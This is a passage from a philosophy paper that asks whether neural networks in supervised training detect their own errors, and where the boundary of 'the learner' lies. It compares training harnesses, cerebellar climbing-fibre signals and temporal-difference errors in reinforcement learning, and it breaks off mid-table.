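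The case also depends on the technician being someone else. If a process in the pupil's own brain had made the same adjustments overnight, using a multiplication table she had memorised, it would be natural to say she had corrected herself in her sleep. The case supports premise 4 only if the process that uses the error lies outside the system it changes.

Unlike an ordinary network, the pupil also has a record of her earlier answers. She might open her exercise book, see 54 in her own handwriting, and notice that she would now write 56. This would be evidence of a mistake on one of the two days, although the technician never told her. A feedforward network keeps no record of its earlier outputs unless someone adds one, and its earlier weights are lost after an update unless the harness has saved them.

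Suppose a farmer wants sheep with heavier fleeces, so each year he weighs the fleeces and breeds only from the sheep with the heaviest. After twenty years the average fleece is a kilogram heavier. The farmer made the measurements and chose the standard, and no sheep received either. A sheep with a light fleece had no lambs, but it never discovered that it fell short. If changing as a result of an error were enough to count as detecting it, the flock would have detected that its wool was too light.

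In the wild, a lineage can come to fail less often without any process that measures or detects its failures. For example, where birds eat the pale moths on dark tree trunks, later generations may be darker, although nothing has compared any moth with the bark and recorded the difference.

The sleeping pupil is a closer analogy for a network in training than the flock is. The harness adjusts the same network that missed the target, whereas the flock improves through the offspring of sheep other than those that fell short. The farmer also has to wait for heavier fleeces to appear, while the derivative gives the optimiser a direction in which to adjust each weight. Someone could therefore accept that the flock detects nothing and still think that the network detects error.

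Bickhard and Campbell would have a further reason not to rely on the flock, because they hold that learning and development within an organism also work by variation and selection. The variations, they say, must be blind where the organism has no earlier knowledge to guide them. The presence of selection therefore isn't enough to rule out detection. On their account, an organism that tries out a new way of acting also encounters the failure and can then change what it does, whereas no single animal in the flock does both.

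### The changed weight

An obvious objection to premise 4 is that the error makes a difference inside the network by changing its weight. After the update, the toy network uses the weight 0.9 every time it runs, so its later outputs differ. If an error is available to a system when it makes a difference that the system can use, this error seems to be available to the network.

The sceptic can reply that the network uses the weight and not the error. In the example, the weight reached 0.9 because an output was too low, but it could also have done so because an output was too high. With a weight of 1.3 and an input of 2, the output is 2.6. If the target is 0.6, the derivative is (2.6 − 0.6) × 2 = 4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. An engineer could also have typed in 0.9 before any training. The three networks behave identically for every input, so nothing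 in their later activity can depend on whether an error occurred or which one it was. In the batch with targets 3 and −1, two errors leave the weight unchanged because their derivatives cancel.

As it stands, this reply requires a learner to preserve a trace of each error, which implies that many animals fail to detect errors they plainly learned from. For example, when a frog has learned to stop snapping at pebbles, the connections in its brain may keep no record of the failed attempts that changed them, and a different history might have left them in the same condition.

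The sceptic should therefore ask whether the error was ever available, including before the change. When the frog's tongue flick does not lead to the internal state its brain indicated, that failure is an event in the frog. It can lead to another flick, a move to a different spot, or a change in the frog's connections. The corresponding event in the toy network's training is the subtraction 1 − 3 = −2, which takes place in the harness and can lead to a weight change or a log entry. Until the optimiser writes the new weight, no state of the network depends on whether its output was right or wrong.

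Premise 4 holds in a narrower form. Being changed as a result of an error does not by itself amount to detecting the error. But if the error was already available to a system's own processes, and those processes made the change, the system may well have detected it. The argument then depends heavily on premise 3, that the harness makes the change from outside the network.

Error detection requires more than a useful change, although a defender of the network might reject this amendment and say that any useful change is enough. When a tailor measures a jacket, finds it too loose and takes it in, the tailor uses an error to improve the jacket, but the jacket has not detected the poor fit. A network differs from a jacket because training can improve its responses to inputs it has never received. This shows how useful the change was, but not whether the network detected the error that led to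 it.

### The network's own part in the gradient

Another objection is that the harness computes the weight change with a backward pass that uses the network's own weights and stored values, although premises 2 and 3 may suggest that a finished correction arrives from outside. Computer scientists also speak of errors that belong to units inside the network. The tutorial *Error Backpropagation*, for example, assigns an error to each hidden unit as well as to each output unit.

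The network can play a large part in this. The two networks in the following table each multiply an input of 2 by a first weight and then by a second. They give the same output but would change in opposite ways.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second weight | 2 | −2 |
| Hidden value | 1 | −1 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Derivative for first weight, if the target is 3 | −4 | +4 |
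| Derivative for first weight, if the target is 1 | +4 | −4 |
| Derivative for first weight, if the target is 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the target is 3, the outputs of networks A and B are both too low by 1. The optimiser raises the first weight of network A but lowers the first weight of network B, so the target and the output alone do not determine the correction.

For a network with one output and the squared loss used so far, the derivative for any weight is a product of two factors:

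derivative of the loss = (output − target) × (rate at which the output changes with the weight).

The first factor depends on the target, while the second depends only on the network and its input. The second factor measures how sensitive the output is to a given weight. For the first weight, it is 2 × 2 = 4 in network A and −2 × 2 = −4 in network B, whether the output is too high, too low or exactly right. Only the first factor distinguishes a wrong output from a right one, and the harness needs the target to compute it.

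If the network has several outputs, the harness sums one such product for each. In a language model trained with cross-entropy, the network supplies even more of the calculation, because the first factor for each token includes the probability the network assigned to that token. But the target still determines which token's score the update should raise.

The objection does correct a careless reading of premise 2. The harness compares the output with the target, but the resulting weight change also depends on the network's internal organisation. This dependence does not make the error available to the network. The technician who adjusts the sleeping pupil's brain also needs a detailed map of its connections, and would adjust another pupil's brain differently even if the wrong answer were the same, but neither pupil gains access to the answer sheet. Similarly, the harness computes the "error"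 of a hidden unit after the forward pass, and the unit never receives it.

A network's sensitivity to its weights could matter more if the network itself computed it and used it in further processing. But in ordinary training, the software computes it in a separate backward pass. One can argue that this pass is as much a part of the network as the forward pass, because it runs through the same connections in the opposite direction. This would challenge premise 3, since the weight change would no longer come wholly from outside. However, the backward pass would still have to start from the difference between the network's output and the target, which the harness computes.

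### Error signals that come from outside

A defender of the network can also appeal to Bickhard and Campbell's view that error signals generally come from outside the system that erred. This is a reply to anyone who relies on premise 2 alone, but the full argument excludes the loss because the result never reaches the network as something it can process, not because the loss comes from outside.

Bickhard and Campbell also say that a system can access the consequences of its outputs "only via consequences for further inputs". A system acts, its surroundings respond, and the response changes what the system receives next. The pupil's written answer leads to a mark on the page, which she then sees. The toy network's output leads to a new weight, but its next input is the one the harness would have given it anyway. Their requirement for an outside signal therefore supports premise 3 more than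 it supports the claim that the network detects error.

Bickhard and Campbell's footnote about a system that generates attempts and tests them is harder for the sceptic to answer. They say that the part producing attempts is not passive, since it has to send them to the part that tests them. A network and a loss function resemble these two parts quite closely, because the network sends its output to the loss function and the result leads to a change in the network.

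The footnote does not specify how the feedback enters the part that produces the attempts. If it must arrive as a signal for that part to process, an ordinary network doesn't receive the required feedback. If it can be a direct change to that part's organisation, the network does receive it, and premise 4 is too strong. The example also assumes that both parts belong to one system with a goal of its own, so it supports the case for the network only for someone willing to treat the network and the harness as such a system.

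### Learning without detecting

The argument has a consequence that some of its supporters may not want. The following three claims cannot all be true:

- A network learns during supervised training.
- Anything that learns must detect the errors from which it learns.
- The network does not detect the errors in its training outputs.

The argument about the loss supports the claim that the network does not detect its own error. Bickhard and Campbell defend the claim that learning requires the learner to detect error. Anyone who accepts both claims has to deny that the network learns. Bickhard and Campbell are willing to say something similar about passive systems because, they argue, a designer has fixed how such a system can change.

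That is a demanding standard for learning. Rumelhart and colleagues fixed the rule for changing the weights of their family-tree network, but they had not given it the four answers it later got right. Its ability to produce them was new. An animal's brain also starts with ways of changing its connections that the animal did not choose. If some animals can learn without ever altering those ways, a fixed rule cannot be what prevents a network from learning.

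It seems better to give up the second claim, at least if "learning" means a lasting improvement that results from experience. Bickhard and Campbell infer it from the idea that an error must trigger the change in a learner. If the network is the learner, supervised training is a counterexample to this inference, because the error triggers the change through a process outside the network. One can then say that the network learns from its errors, as the sleeping pupil learns to write 56, though neither detects its errors.

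The inference can still hold if the learner is a larger system made up of the network, the harness and the optimiser. The harness produces the comparison, the optimiser uses it to change the weights, and the network's next outputs are compared in turn. Within this system, the error is available before the weights change, and it guides what happens next.

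## What counts as the learner: the network, the optimiser or the whole training process

The network, the harness and the data together can contain an error signal that the network alone never receives. Whether the learner detects its errors therefore depends on which of these parts count as the learner. An engineer who says "the model learned from its mistakes" could mean any of four things.

| What counts as the learner | Does it detect an error? | What does the detecting | What the error is about |
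|---|---|---|---|
| The weights and the forward pass | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| The network and the optimiser | It receives an error signal from outside and uses it | The optimiser responds to the gradient | How the weights should change |
| The whole training process, with loss code and data | Yes | The loss function and the backward pass | A mismatch between the output and the stored target |
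| The deployed model | Not the training error, though it may detect others | The forward pass, if the results of earlier outputs return as input | The task in hand |

The argument about the sleeping pupil already covers the weights and the forward pass, but the other three cases need more discussion.

### The network and its optimiser

The optimiser is usually part of the harness, but one could also group it with the network, as the part of the learner that carries out the learning. This pair receives the input 2, produces the output 1, gets back the derivative −4 and raises its own weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The −4 depends on the output, so the pair meets Bickhard and Campbell's requirement that an output be followed by an input that depends on it. The derivative also works somewhat like pain in their account, because the pair responds to it by changing its own organisation.

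The likeness to pain is weaker for optimisers that carry over part of each change to the next step. Suppose the optimiser carries over 90%, and the output on the next example is exactly right. The derivative is zero, but the optimiser still adds 0.9 times the previous change of 0.4, or 0.36, and the weight goes from 0.9 to 1.26. The network and optimiser together have changed themselves after a correct output because of an error one step earlier, so they keep a trace of past errors that the network alone lacks.

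The derivative gives the optimiser very little information about the output. If the input is 4, the weight is 0.5 and the target is 3, the output is 2 and the derivative is (2 − 3) × 4 = −4. This is the same derivative as in the original example, although the output now misses by 1 instead of 2. In principle, the network and optimiser together could work out the size of the miss. In the original example, dividing −4 by the input, 2, gives −2, and subtracting this from the output, 1, gives the target, 3. But ordinary optimisers don't do this calculation, and they usually couldn't once the harness has averaged the derivatives over a batch.

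If the backward pass also counts as part of the pair, the signal from outside is the −2, which means the output was too low by 2. Moving the boundary this way makes the external error signal about the output instead of a weight, although the software runs exactly as before.

### The whole training process

If the loss function and the data also count as part of the learner, the comparison that produces the error happens inside it, so the error is available to the learner's own processes.

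The whole training process resembles the system in Bickhard and Campbell's footnote, because the network generates attempts and the loss function tests them. They put "learning" in quotation marks there because such a system can learn only by the error criteria it already contains.

This limit applies to the criteria, and the process can still produce results that nobody put into it. Rumelhart and colleagues' network completed four family facts that its training had left out. But the process cannot discover that a target is wrong. It registers an error when the face network correctly answers "female" to the mislabelled picture, because it detects disagreement with its data, whether or not the network is mistaken about the face.

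Bickhard and Campbell raise a harder problem. They argue that a system able to determine its errors entirely by itself would not need to learn. A training process that contains its own data comes close to being such a system, since it could answer the input 2 by looking up 3 in the data. But people train networks to handle inputs outside the data, and for those the process has no answers and cannot compute an error.

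The training process is like a student whose textbook has solutions at the back. She can find every mistake in her exercises. Those mistakes are real and she can use them, and practising on the exercises may prepare her for the examination, where she will have no solutions to check. Likewise, the training process detects the network's errors on the training examples, but this gives no reason to think it can detect errors on anything else.

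### The deployed model

A deployed model with frozen weights detects no training error, because nothing computes one. In *Transforming Agency*, a paper on whether language models are agents, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out that a model in use keeps no trace of what it processes, except for the outputs that return to it as input. They compare it to the main character in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

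However, companies rarely deploy a network by itself. Barandiaran and Almendros describe common additions such as external memory and tools, including consoles that run code. Suppose a language model writes a program that crashes when the console runs it, and the error message is added to the model's next input. If the model uses the message to rewrite the program, the deployed system has acted, received a consequence of its action and used it, without any change to its weights.

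This error concerns the program, not how far the model's predictions were from a training text. A deployed system can therefore detect errors that the training process never computed and still detect none of the errors it did compute.

### A teaching signal from another part of the brain

Brains also divide this work among their parts. The best-studied example is the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026) describes its Purkinje cells, which carry the output of its outer layer, the cerebellar cortex. In humans, each Purkinje cell receives about a million connections from parallel fibres, which carry varied information about the current situation. It also receives one or two climbing fibres from a separate structure, the inferior olive. A climbing fibre fires at most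 about three times a second, but its signal changes the strength of the parallel-fibre connections. Over time, the Purkinje cell comes to predict when the climbing fibre will fire.

According to *Unsupervised nonmotor learning in the human cerebellum*, a reason for having two pathways is that the error can drive learning without corrupting the information about the situation. Network training separates the input from the gradient in much the same way.

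In a standard experiment, a mouse sees a light and then feels a puff of air on its eye. After enough repetitions, it closes the eye before the puff arrives. In *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024) replaced the puff with a laser. They had made the mice's climbing fibres sensitive to light, so the laser made the fibres fire. The laser alone hardly made the mice blink, but over several days they began to close the eye in response to the light that came before it. When the researchers lengthened the interval between the light and the laser from 300 to 500 milliseconds, the mice closed the eye later. In mice that received real puffs, even a slight weakening of the climbing-fibre signal prevented learning.

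When the puff is real, the olive supplies the teaching signal, the connections change, and the mouse learns. Nobody denies that the mouse learns from the puff just because the connections never received information about its eye. Someone who says the mouse learns should, it seems, also be willing to say that a training process learns when the loss function supplies the signal and the network changes.

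The laser experiment is closer to the case of the network and its optimiser. The experimenters trigger the signal, and nothing has touched the mouse's eye. But the mouse's own nerve cells carry the signal and its own processes change the connections, whereas the technician who adjusted the sleeping pupil's brain bypassed any such processes. The mouse has the means to detect an error, and the experimenters activated it when there was no error.

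Climbing fibres don't always behave like a gradient. Diedrichsen and McDougle report that in tasks with rewards they often signal that an outcome was surprising, but not whether it was better or worse than expected. The simple picture fits movement better. In *Purkinje cells of the cerebellum control deceleration of tongue movements*, animals licked food from sharply angled tubes, and about 15% of the licks failed. The climbing fibres fired much more when the tongue hit the far edge of the tube, and less than usual when it went in. This is very like Bickhard's frog, because a failed action produces an event in the animal that a successful one does not.

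Network training still differs in one way. The inferior olive, the cerebellum and the eyelid belong to one body, which everyone would have counted as a single thing before asking what had learned. Nobody has a similar reason to count a network, some loss code and a folder of data as a single thing, so anyone making the comparison has to give an independent reason for grouping them.

### What would make a boundary principled

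Without a reason to prefer one boundary for the learner, people can choose the one that gives the answer they want. A sceptic can count only the network as the learner and conclude that the learner doesn't detect its own errors, while a defender can include the whole training process and conclude that it does.

One candidate criterion is causal integration, which groups together parts that constantly affect one another. The network and the harness do so at every training step. But this criterion leaves the learner's boundary unclear, since an engineer who watches the loss and lowers the learning rate also affects every later step. Barandiaran and Almendros find the same difficulty within the model. They write that it is hard to tell whether the system is the input that passes through the model, the blocks of operations that transform the input, or the hardware, which works in the same way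 whatever it is processing.

Persistence after training is a reason to count the network as the learner, but it can't determine whether the network has detected an error. The weights survive training, while the engineers may use the harness for something else the next day. This identifies the network as the thing that has improved. But a jacket also persists after a tailor has taken it in, even though it was the tailor who noticed the poor fit.

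A better criterion is whether a system's own activity affects it. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity and is "not even directly affected by it". This is true of the weights of a model in use. In training, the network's outputs do affect its weights, but only through the harness, so whether the claim holds there depends on what counts as "directly". The whole training process includes the harness, so it affects itself without anything external. This criterion is close to Bickhard and Campbell's own, since both concern whether the consequences of what a system does affect it. It favours counting the whole process as the learner during training, and the deployed system when it uses tools.

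The most demanding criterion is self-maintenance. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to be an individual, to be the source of its interactions with its environment and to regulate them by norms. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these requirements to language models. On their account, an individual must produce itself, or at least sustain itself, and in doing so distinguish itself from an environment that it helps to define. A bacterium meets this condition because its metabolism makes both its components and the membrane around them, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer's decision.

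An individual can also sustain itself through behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros describe people as networks of habits that last because people keep acting on them. They use themselves as an example, since they remain philosophers partly by struggling to write a good paper. *Defining Agency* also doesn't restrict agency to living organisms, so a machine could qualify as an agent.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because it depends on people and their tools for its existence and upkeep, and operates in an environment that others have fixed in advance. Their case is convincing, but it applies equally to the whole training process, since an ordinary harness does not write its own code or repair its own servers. Requiring self-maintenance excludes all four candidates, so it can't help us choose among them.

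A wider boundary might satisfy it. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach to agency can recognise autonomous agents that contain humans but are not themselves human. A company that trains models and sells access to them to pay for its servers maintains itself to some extent. It also detects errors, for example when customers leave. But these are the company's errors, and its employees detect most of them.

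Barandiaran and Almendros also propose individuality as a condition of autonomous agency, but autonomous agency is a stronger notion than error detection. The heating controller with a timer and a second heater could register that its first heater had failed, even though it did nothing to keep itself in existence. Agreeing that a language model is not an autonomous agent therefore does not settle whether it detects errors. Someone who holds that nothing can go wrong for a system with nothing at stake would reject this separation of agency from error detection, but that view is about where the standard for error comes from.

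Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a more general challenge in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a chosen frame of reference, and that this holds for each of the conditions in *Defining Agency*, including individuality. Designers of reinforcement learners make a similar choice when they decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. If Abel and colleagues are right, there may be no single correct boundary between the two.

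Even so, some answers would be wrong. A train passenger can be at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. Likewise, once someone has specified which parts make up the learner, anyone can check in the code whether the comparison happens inside it and which parts receive the result. It would be a mistake to establish a finding for one boundary and then report it for another.

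### Removing the harness, or leaving it in place

If engineers remove the harness after training, the toy network keeps its weight of 1.5 and still multiplies by it. The skill remains, but the error signal is gone. This might seem to prove that the learner was the network, if one looks for the skill, or the harness, if one looks for the error signal.

A study of mice suggests that removing part of a system can show what that part contributes to learning, but not whether it belongs to the learner. *Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory* reports that blocking the climbing-fibre signal while mice were learning a movement impaired the memory. Blocking it later neither erased the memory nor stopped the mice from using it. The mouse was the learner throughout, whether or not it still needed the signal.

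The mice kept their climbing fibres, which could carry signals again once the researchers stopped blocking them. An ordinary deployed network has no such inactive teaching pathway, so someone would have to build a harness around it again.

Engineers can also leave the harness in place permanently. Suppose a user enters 4, the toy network returns 6, and the user types in the correct answer, 8. The harness computes a derivative of (6 − 8) × 4 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the optimiser raises the weight from 1.5 to 1.9. The next time someone enters 4, the network returns 7.6.

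Because this training never ends, the harness persists along with the network, and the product that people use includes both. Persistence is therefore no longer a reason to count only the network as the learner. The problem of the stored solutions also disappears, since the 8 arrived only after the network had answered. There is much stronger reason to call this system a single learner that detects its errors and learns from them than there is for an ordinary training process. But the forward pass is unchanged. It computes 7.6 without access to the 8, and nothing in it indicates that the answer is still too low.

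### Whether a larger learner changes the subject

A sceptic may object that counting more than the network as the learner replaces the original question, whether the network detects its own errors, with an easier one. In the same way, testing a pupil together with her teacher would not show whether the pupil can spot her own spelling mistakes.

The defender can reply that the network alone is not the learner. Without an optimiser, its weights would not change, however many examples it processed. If learning is a process of change guided by error, the network is only the part that changes, much like the connections in the mouse's cerebellum. On this view, the sceptic, not the defender, changed the subject by asking about only part of the learner.

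The reply is right about what carries out the learning. But people also say that something has learned when it ends up with a skill, and in this sense the network has learned. It can still give good answers after its developers have deleted the harness. A mouse carries out the learning and keeps the skill itself, whereas in ordinary supervised training the whole process carries out the learning and the network keeps the skill.

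"The learner" can mean either the network or the whole training process, as long as a writer doesn't mix the two meanings. If a bakery finds that its loaves are burning and resets the oven timer, the bakery has detected the problem. The timer now works better, but it hasn't detected anything. Similarly, millions of errors registered by a training process are no evidence that the resulting chatbot can recognise one.

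## Value estimates and temporal-difference errors

In supervised training, a network can't compute its own loss because the target is in the harness's data. A reinforcement learner has no such targets, only the rewards that follow its actions. Some reinforcement learners also predict future reward, and the temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between one of these predictions and the reward and next prediction that follow it. The TD error is probably the best candidate in machine learning for an error that a learner computes for itself, provided that "the learner" includes both the predictions and the rule that revises them.

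### Predicting reward and revising the prediction

A state is the situation the learner is in, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard, and an action is one of the moves available there. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose its actions. After each action, the learner receives a reward, a number that may be zero, and enters a new state.

Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if the next action brings it, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The value of a state is the average total discounted reward that follows it if the learner keeps to its policy. The learner doesn't know this value, so it uses a value estimate, V.

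True values obey a simple relation. The total reward from now on is the next reward plus γ times the total from the next state on. The true value of a state is therefore, on average, the next reward plus γ times the true value of the next state. The TD error, δ, measures how far the learner's estimates depart from this relation on a single step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way.

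Suppose that state A leads to state B, and that leaving B ends the task. The learner's estimates are V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The move from A to B brings no reward, so

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22.

The learner adds a fraction of this error to its estimate for A. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(A) becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

This error arises from two of the learner's own estimates, without any reward. The environment supplied only the transition from A to B. If A had led instead to a state with an estimate of 0.2, the error would have been 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32.

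The task ends when the learner leaves B, so there is no later value to add. If the reward is 1, the error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and V(B) rises to 0.82. If the reward is 0, the error is −0.8, and V(B) falls to 0.72.

People revise estimates in a similar way. A hiker sets out for a hut she thinks is three hours away. After an hour she reaches a ridge and judges that the hut is still three hours away. She can change her estimate for the whole walk to four hours before she reaches the hut, although her second judgement may also be wrong.

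A single TD error can even have the wrong sign. If the reward on leaving B is 0, the learner received nothing after A, so its estimate of 0.5 was 0.5 too high for that occasion. Yet the error on leaving A was +0.22, and V(A) went up. Adding the discounted second error to the first, with the original estimates throughout, gives the correct amount: 0.22 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.5. But the second error changes only V(B), so the missing reward affects V(A) only on later visits. On the next move from A to B, the error is 0.9 × 0.72 − 0.522 = 0.126, which is smaller but still positive.

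### Comparison with a training loss

| | Loss in supervised training | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prediction is | In the network's output | In the learner's value estimate |
| Where the target is | In the harness's data | Nowhere in advance; the learner forms it from the reward and its next estimate |
| When the outcome arrives | Before training starts, since the target is already on file | One step after the prediction |
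| Whether the learner's action produced it | No | Usually, because the action affects the reward and the next state |

The toy network's target of 3 stays the same when the network changes, whereas the target for V(A), which was 0.72, changes whenever V(B) does. A TD learner therefore corrects one estimate with another that may be no more accurate. But it can compute errors in situations for which nobody has prepared a right answer, as long as it keeps receiving rewards.

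When a task has too many states to store an estimate for each, a neural network computes the estimates. It runs once for A and once for B, and neither forward pass includes the subtraction. A separate routine computes δ and multiplies it by the rate at which V(A) changes with each weight, and the optimiser uses the results to update the weights. The value network by itself is therefore like the toy network, in that the error changes its weights but is never one of its inputs.

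A value network needs much less added to it than the toy network does to make a system that detects its own errors. It needs a routine that performs one subtraction and a channel that delivers the reward, while the toy network needs a loss function and a store of correct answers. Reinforcement learning researchers usually count the subtraction routine as part of the learner, so this result doesn't require redefining the learner.

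The learner's action is less essential than it may seem from the table. Suppose a token starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right at random until it leaves the row. The reward is 1 if it leaves on the right and 0 otherwise. A TD learner that only watches can learn that the middle square is worth about 0.5.

This learner is passive by Bickhard and Campbell's criterion, because its predictions don't affect its next input. Yet it can distinguish, at least roughly, inputs that signal a mistake from other inputs, because only some inputs disagree with its earlier estimates. A designer built the reward channel and the subtraction into the learner, as Bickhard and Campbell could object, but that objection concerns where the learner's standard came from. The learner still has a signal that depends on whether its prediction failed. Their requirement that the learner act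 therefore seems too strong for error detection, even if representation requires action.

### Anticipations that can fail

The TD error is closer to Bickhard's own account when it involves actions. Many reinforcement learners estimate a value, Q(s, a), for each action in each state instead of a single value for the state. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward predicted to follow if the learner takes action a in state s.

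These estimates resemble what Bickhard attributes to the frog. Bickhard and Campbell note that if a predatory bird's shadow appears as the frog is about to flick its tongue, the frog will most likely jump into the water instead. Detecting the fly therefore indicates that the frog could flick its tongue and eat, but doesn't force it to. A learner with action values likewise has an estimate for each available action and can take any of them. Once it has acted, the result can agree or disagree with the estimate for that action. The reward reaches the learner as a number, so the learner can register that a result was worse than estimated without representing flies or anything else in the outside world. This satisfies Bickhard's requirement that the anticipated outcome be internal.

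The TD error also meets the narrower condition from the argument about the training loss. The error of −0.8 is present in the learner before any estimate changes, and the learner's own rule uses it to make the change.

The fit is poorer where outcomes vary by chance. Suppose that leaving B brings a reward of 1 on 80% of visits and nothing on the rest. The estimate V(B) = 0.8 is exactly right, but every visit produces an error. The error is 0.2 when the reward comes and −0.8 when it doesn't, which averages out to zero over many visits. A single TD error shows only that the outcome differed from the estimate. To find out whether the estimate is wrong, the learner would have to average the errors over many visits, and ordinary TD learners don't keep such a record. They change the estimate slightly after each visit, and the changes roughly cancel.

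A value estimate also doesn't specify which state is supposed to come next. If an action leads to an unexpected state with the same estimated value and reward as the expected one, the TD error is unchanged. The frog's indication concerns a particular internal state, so reaching a different one would count as a failure for the frog.

Learners with a model of their environment come closer in this respect. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the states that should follow each action and another of the rewards to expect in each state, and chooses its actions by calculating several steps ahead. A learner with these tables has the information it needs to register that an action led to a different state from the one it should have, even when the two states are equally valuable.

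### Errors that the learner cannot find

Suppose two states, A and B, lead only to each other and never bring any reward. The learner gives both a value of 5 and does not discount, so γ = 1. On every move,

δ = 0 + 1 × 5 − 5 = 0.

The true value of both states is 0, since no reward ever comes, but the error stays at zero and the estimates never change. If the learner had started with 5 for A and 3 for B, it would register errors, and these would move the two estimates closer until they were equal, at some number between 3 and 5 that would still be wrong.

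A discount factor of 0.9 solves this problem, because each move then gives an error of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 and the estimates shrink towards 0. Letting B sometimes lead to the end of the task without reward would also solve it, because the error on leaving would be 0 − 5 = −5. Standard definitions of value exclude endless tasks without discounting, so practitioners are unlikely to build this loop, but it shows that a TD learner depends on something other than its own estimates, such as a reward, a discount or a final state whose value the designer has fixed at 0. The TD error measures how consistent the estimates are with one another and with the rewards, but consistent estimates can all be wrong.

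A more common failure is that a wrong estimate keeps the learner from the experience that would correct it, as when a walker avoids a rope because she takes it for a snake. Suppose a learner can press two levers. It estimates the left lever at 0.6, which is correct, and the right at 0.2, when the true value is 0.9. If it always presses the lever with the higher estimate, it never presses the right one, and no TD error for that lever ever arises. Designers therefore often make the learner choose at random some of the time, so that it eventually presses the right lever and finds that its estimate was too low. Both versions use the same TD rule, but only the second discovers the mistake, so whether a learner can detect an error depends partly on how it behaves.

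### Where the agent ends and the reward begins

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning calls the learner and decision-maker the "agent" and everything it interacts with the "environment". Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually part of its environment, and so are an animal's muscles and sense organs.

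Sutton and Barto also treat the reward as part of the environment, even when a device inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task. In one of their examples, a robot receives a reward of 1 for each empty drink can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The equipment that counts the cans and measures the charge may be inside the robot's casing, but the agent cannot set the reward. If it could, it could give itself any reward without collecting cans.

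The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may know about things beyond it. An agent could know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works but be unable to solve it. Designers can also draw the boundary in different places for different purposes. In a complicated robot, for example, one agent's decisions may form part of the state that another agent receives.

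Taken literally, the rule would exclude more from the agent than Sutton and Barto intend. An ordinary TD learner cannot change its learning rate or replace its update rule, but Sutton and Barto still count learning as something the agent does. The rule is meant for defining a task and works well for that, but it doesn't determine which pieces of software make up the learner.

With the boundary between agent and environment in its usual place, the agent computes the TD error from its own two value estimates and the reward, and the environment supplies the reward and the next state. Rafiee and Sutton similarly argue that a reinforcement learner, unlike a network in supervised training, evaluates its own behaviour, but by criteria that come from outside in the form of the reward function.

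They add that a control system such as a thermostat measures only its current distance from the target, whereas a reinforcement learner can assess an action by what it leads to later. A step that brings no immediate reward may therefore still be a good one. The 0.22 for moving from A to B is an example.

Rafiee and Sutton base the evaluation on the agent's rewards, but a reward alone doesn't show whether things went well. A reward of 1 at the end of a task gives an error of 0.2 if the learner had estimated 0.8, and −0.5 if it had estimated 1.5. If a learner faces a single repeated choice and compares each reward with the average of earlier ones, adding 4 to every reward doesn't change what it comes to prefer. The evaluation therefore depends on comparing the reward with an estimate, and Rafiee and Sutton's claim is strongest for learners that make this comparison.

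### Agency and error detection

Butlin draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action to argue that the difference between the two kinds of training makes reinforcement learners real agents. On Dretske's account, a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state is correlated with some feature of the environment. A bird that finds red pellets tasty and learns to peck at them meets this condition.

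Butlin objects that an image classifier also satisfies Dretske's conditions. AlexNet is a neural network trained by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas come to produce a certain pattern of activity in it, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because the pattern is correlated with pandas. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak.

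He compares AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, with the game score as its reward. During training, AlexNet receives feedback that specifies the correct label, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN receives only the change in the score and the next screen, which both depend on the action it has just taken, and never the true value of that action. An action that leaves the score unchanged may still be needed to reach situations where high scores are possible.

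DQN uses the TD error to learn to take actions whose reward comes later. If a high reward follows state B, the estimate for B rises, and the next move from A to B gives a positive error for the action taken in A. Over many games, the estimates also rise for earlier actions in the sequence that led to the reward. DQN may then prefer an action in A that brings less immediate reward than another.

Butlin calls outputs of this kind instrumental, because the system produces them for what they make possible later. He proposes that an agent is a system that produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a learning process that is sensitive to their instrumental value. This process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

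This standard is weaker than the one Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set in *Defining Agency*, which requires a system to maintain itself. Butlin sets their account aside as too closely tied to biology. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* also concludes that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that learners which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of a further form of agency.

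Butlin's conclusion might seem to settle whether reinforcement learners detect errors, but agency in his sense and error detection can occur separately.

| System | Agent, according to Butlin | Computes an error in its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet in training | No | No, unless the label store and loss function count as part of it |
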